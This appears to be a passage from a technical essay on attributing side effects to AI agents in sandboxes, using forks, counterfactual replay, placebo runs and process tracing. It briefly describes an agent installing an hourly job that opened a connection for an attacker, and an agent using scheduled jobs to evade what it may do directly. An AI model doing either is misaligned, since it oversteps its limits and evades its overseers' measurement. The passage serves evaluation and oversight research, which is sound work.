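For 10 agent runs and 30 null runs, the tail adds 960 hours of sandbox time to the original 40. It also raises the noise floor. If each occasional path still has a 2% chance of changing each hour, it has about a 40% chance of changing over 25 hours. About 79 occasional paths then change per run, with a standard deviation of 7 instead of 2. The operator should therefore record the state at minute 60 as well as at the end, so that a day's drift doesn't hide small early effects.

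Moving the clock forward to 2:55 takes far less time, but it may start every overdue job at once and cause logins or certificates to expire. The operator has to move the clock in the null runs too, and even then the sandbox will lack the changes that would have built up during the skipped hours, such as a night's worth of log entries.

Some edits take effect only after an event that never happens in an idle sandbox, however long the tail. In the volume example, the login program starts only when someone logs in, and the other edit takes effect only when someone opens a terminal. To catch such edits, the operator can end every run, with or without an agent, with the same scripted restart, login and new terminal. A useful tail is also impossible in some test environments, such as SentinelBench, which cancels its remaining events as soon as the agent reports that it has finished.

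### Forking before a suspicious command

Forks can connect an effect with one command. In the example, the operator could fork the sandbox just before the commands at minutes 20 and 35. Each time, one copy idles until minute 60 while the other executes the command and then idles. The four branches take

2 × 40 + 2 × 25 = 130 minutes,

compared with 1,830 minutes for a branch at every minute of the run. The first pair differs in the removed link and the four rotation paths, and the second in the three timer files. Chance adds about five occasional paths to the first difference and three to the second. To see the nightly deletion, the operator would have to let the second pair run until after three o'clock.

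The forks must include running programs as well as files. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that the usual method with Docker, a common container system, is to stop the container, save it and start it again, which discards everything in memory. If a service's timer counts from its last start, the timer would then restart, and the fork itself would change when the job runs. *TimeTravelContainer* describes a fork that copies processes, memory, files and network state together.

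*BunshinRL* (2026) describes another system of this kind, which can make several copies of one frozen sandbox. Letting three or four copies idle shows how much the background varies from the moment of the freeze. The system also preserves the process IDs visible to programs inside the sandbox, which removes one source of meaningless differences.

*DeltaBox* reduces the overhead further by taking its checkpoints while the agent waits for the model's reply. It can also skip the checkpoint after a command that only reads files and repeat that command when it restores the state. This saves memory but assumes that reading changes nothing, which is false for software that changes when it is read, like the clinic's page.

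A restored copy can look complete and still behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with 24 saved states from an agent benchmark in which tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of the model. The restored copies had identical hashes and behaved like one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases at 20%.

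The snapshots did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault. An operator can detect it by continuing the original run under a fixed script and comparing a restored copy with it. This comparison needs the detailed records, because the benchmark's final score was the same in every case.

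If the check fails, forks can still be useful. Two branches that start from the same restored copy share its faults, so the difference between them is still valid for that copy, though it may not describe what happened in the original run.

### Repeating the run without one action

Operators who have no snapshot from the middle of a run can repeat the run from the start and leave out one command. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes the effect of an event eᵢ as

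ΔU(eᵢ) = U(τ) − U(τ[eᵢ → ∅]),

where τ is the full record of the run, U is some measure of its outcome, and the second term repeats the run with the event removed. Let U be the expected number of changed paths. Without the command that turned off log rotation, the example has 117 changed paths instead of 114, so the command's effect is −3. It changed one path itself and prevented four other changes. Without the timer installation the number is 111, so that command's effect is 3.

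In this case the two effects add up to the total effect, which is zero. Effects may not add up when commands overlap. Suppose the agent had stopped log rotation both by removing the link and by deleting the job's settings. Leaving out only one of these commands would not bring the rotation back, so neither would seem to have prevented it.

*Causal Agent Replay* handles such cases with Shapley values, which average an action's contribution over every order in which the actions could be added. Whichever command comes first, removing the link or deleting the settings, prevents four changes and the other prevents none, so each gets credit for preventing two. In a simulated test with a known answer, the method gave two interacting steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step a value of about zero. But 20 actions have more than a million combinations, so in practice the method tries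 a random sample that fits a fixed budget.

If you replay a run without one of its commands, a later command may fail because it needs something the omitted command created. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* adds that the text record of a run can't restore hidden state, undo irreversible operations or bring back the earlier state of an outside service.

The operator must also choose whether to repeat the agent's later commands exactly or let the model choose new ones. Exact repetition shows what the omitted command did, given everything else the agent did. If the model chooses new commands, it might respond to the still-rotating logs by turning rotation off, and the omitted command would then seem to have made no difference. Both results can be correct, because the second includes the model's response to the omission.

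Pakhomov and Nijkamp draw a related distinction for studies of why agents fail. Suppose an early mistake damaged a file and left a misleading message in the agent's history. Correcting only the message, with the sandbox unchanged, measures the direct effect of what the agent reads. To measure the mistake's total effect, the run has to start from before the mistake, so that the file is intact too.

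### Shared seeds and placebo runs

Using the same seed for both runs of a pair can make the comparison more precise. Buffalo and colleagues give the variance of the average difference over M pairs as

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M,

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without the intervention and Cov is their covariance, which is high if they rise and fall together. In the constructed example, the number of changed paths has a variance of about 3.9. With independent seeds, the difference between two runs has a variance of 7.8. If the same occasional paths always changed in both runs, the variance would be zero.

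This advantage fades once the runs diverge. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that paired simulations quickly lose covariance after the first difference, because the random numbers no longer match the same events. Buffalo and colleagues remedy this by calculating each random number from the seed and the name of the event that needs it. Path 57 then gets the same number no matter how many the agent's commands use. An operator can build this into a simulated mail server or shop, but not into an ordinary operating system.

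When chance still affects a comparison, a placebo run can measure how much. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used one in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* to test a program that takes over from a simulated robot when it stalls. The seed fixed the scene, but the robot's control model still chose its movements partly at random. On a hammering task, the robot succeeded in 54% of attempts without help. Of the attempts that failed, 63.5% succeeded when the researchers repeated them with the corrector, and 43.2% succeeded when they reran the same seed without it.

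Repeating an attempt can also turn a success into a failure. This happened to 29.1% of the successes with the corrector and to 36.8% in the placebo runs. The net changes in the success rate are therefore

0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 ≈ 0.135 with the corrector, and

0.432 × 0.46 − 0.368 × 0.54 ≈ 0 in the placebo runs.

The corrector raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points. Subtracting the placebo leaves that average unchanged but greatly reduces the number of rescued failures that can be credited to the corrector. The equivalent placebo in a sandbox is a repeat of the agent's run with every command included. If a missing file reappears in 40% of those repeats, its reappearance when the operator omits a command is weak evidence that the command caused it to go missing.

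The placebo runs should take place alongside the others. Sheng and colleagues ran the same 324 attempts without the corrector in each of eleven rounds, with identical code, and the success rate varied by 14.5 percentage points between rounds. Chance alone would account for roughly 9 points, or somewhat more because the attempts included repeats of the same seeds. They found no trend over time and do not explain the remaining variation.

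*ReplayRCA* selects runs by repeating each agent's original action five times and keeping only runs with a stable outcome, which left 103 of 143 candidates. This reduces noise, but the results then apply only to stable runs. An operator who discarded every run in which the background reacted unpredictably would lose the cases that most need an explanation.

### Sham agents and process tracing

A sham agent can separate changes triggered by reading from those triggered by edits. In the clinic task, a sham agent that opened the same pages in the same order would also move the session. The changed record would appear in both the real run and the sham run but not in an ordinary null run, which would show that reading caused it. A sham agent would reveal nothing new in the log-rotation example, because both indirect effects there come from edits.

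Process tracing can be used to look for the cause within a single run. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that an earlier tracer, AgentSight, follows only the agent's process and its descendants. It therefore misses a scheduled job, which the system's scheduler starts, perhaps long after the agent has exited. Their own tracer, also called AgentLoupe, attaches a label to each exchange with the language model and passes it along with the data. When a labeled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens the file.

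In one test, an agent installed an hourly job that opened a connection for an attacker. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the exchange in which the agent wrote the job's script. Running AgentLoupe made three ordinary tasks take between 4.5% and 8.0% longer.

Labels can also spread too far. A nightly backup program that opened one of the agent's files could pass the label on to everything it wrote afterward. AgentLoupe has rules to limit this, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it assigns a label wrongly or misses a real connection. A tracer also records only events, so it can't record a job that failed to start. In the log-rotation example, it could link the nightly deletion to the agent, but only a comparison with null runs would reveal the missing rotation.

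### Whether triggered changes count as the agent's

Whether a change should count as the agent's is debatable even when the agent is known to have triggered it. One argument for counting it is that the change would not have happened without the agent, and the system's owner has to deal with it either way. Excluding such changes would also create a loophole, because an agent could use a scheduled job to do things it may not do directly.

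The argument against counting the reaction as the agent's effect is that it may depend mostly on the other program. Suppose a backup program has a bug that deletes its archive whenever a file name contains a space. The agent saves such a file, as any user might. If the lost archive counts against the agent, the same harmless behavior scores well in one sandbox and badly in another.

*Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* examines the same dilemma for an AI system that is penalized for its side effects. In its example, the system pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it. If the penalty includes the effects of people's reactions, the system has an incentive to prevent people from acting, which the essay calls clinginess. If the penalty excludes them, the system can avoid it by getting people to do the damage. The essay expresses doubt that any simple rule can distinguish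 forcing someone to break a vase from doing something after which that person freely breaks one. A commenter proposes extending the treatment of people to other processes in the environment that react to the system.

The case for excluding reactions is weaker for software than for people. The essay's aim of protecting human autonomy doesn't apply to a log-rotation job, which has no autonomy. The incentive problem also disappears if the operator only measures the agent.

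An operator can therefore report the total effect as the damage to the system and judge the agent's conduct separately. In judging conduct, it is reasonable to count an indirect effect if the agent set up the mechanism itself or could have foreseen the reaction from information it had. The missing log rotation and the nightly deletion would count. The deleted archive would count only if the agent had a way to learn about the fault, for example from a warning in the backup program's documentation. The clinic's move would not count, because the test designers planned it and hid the trigger.
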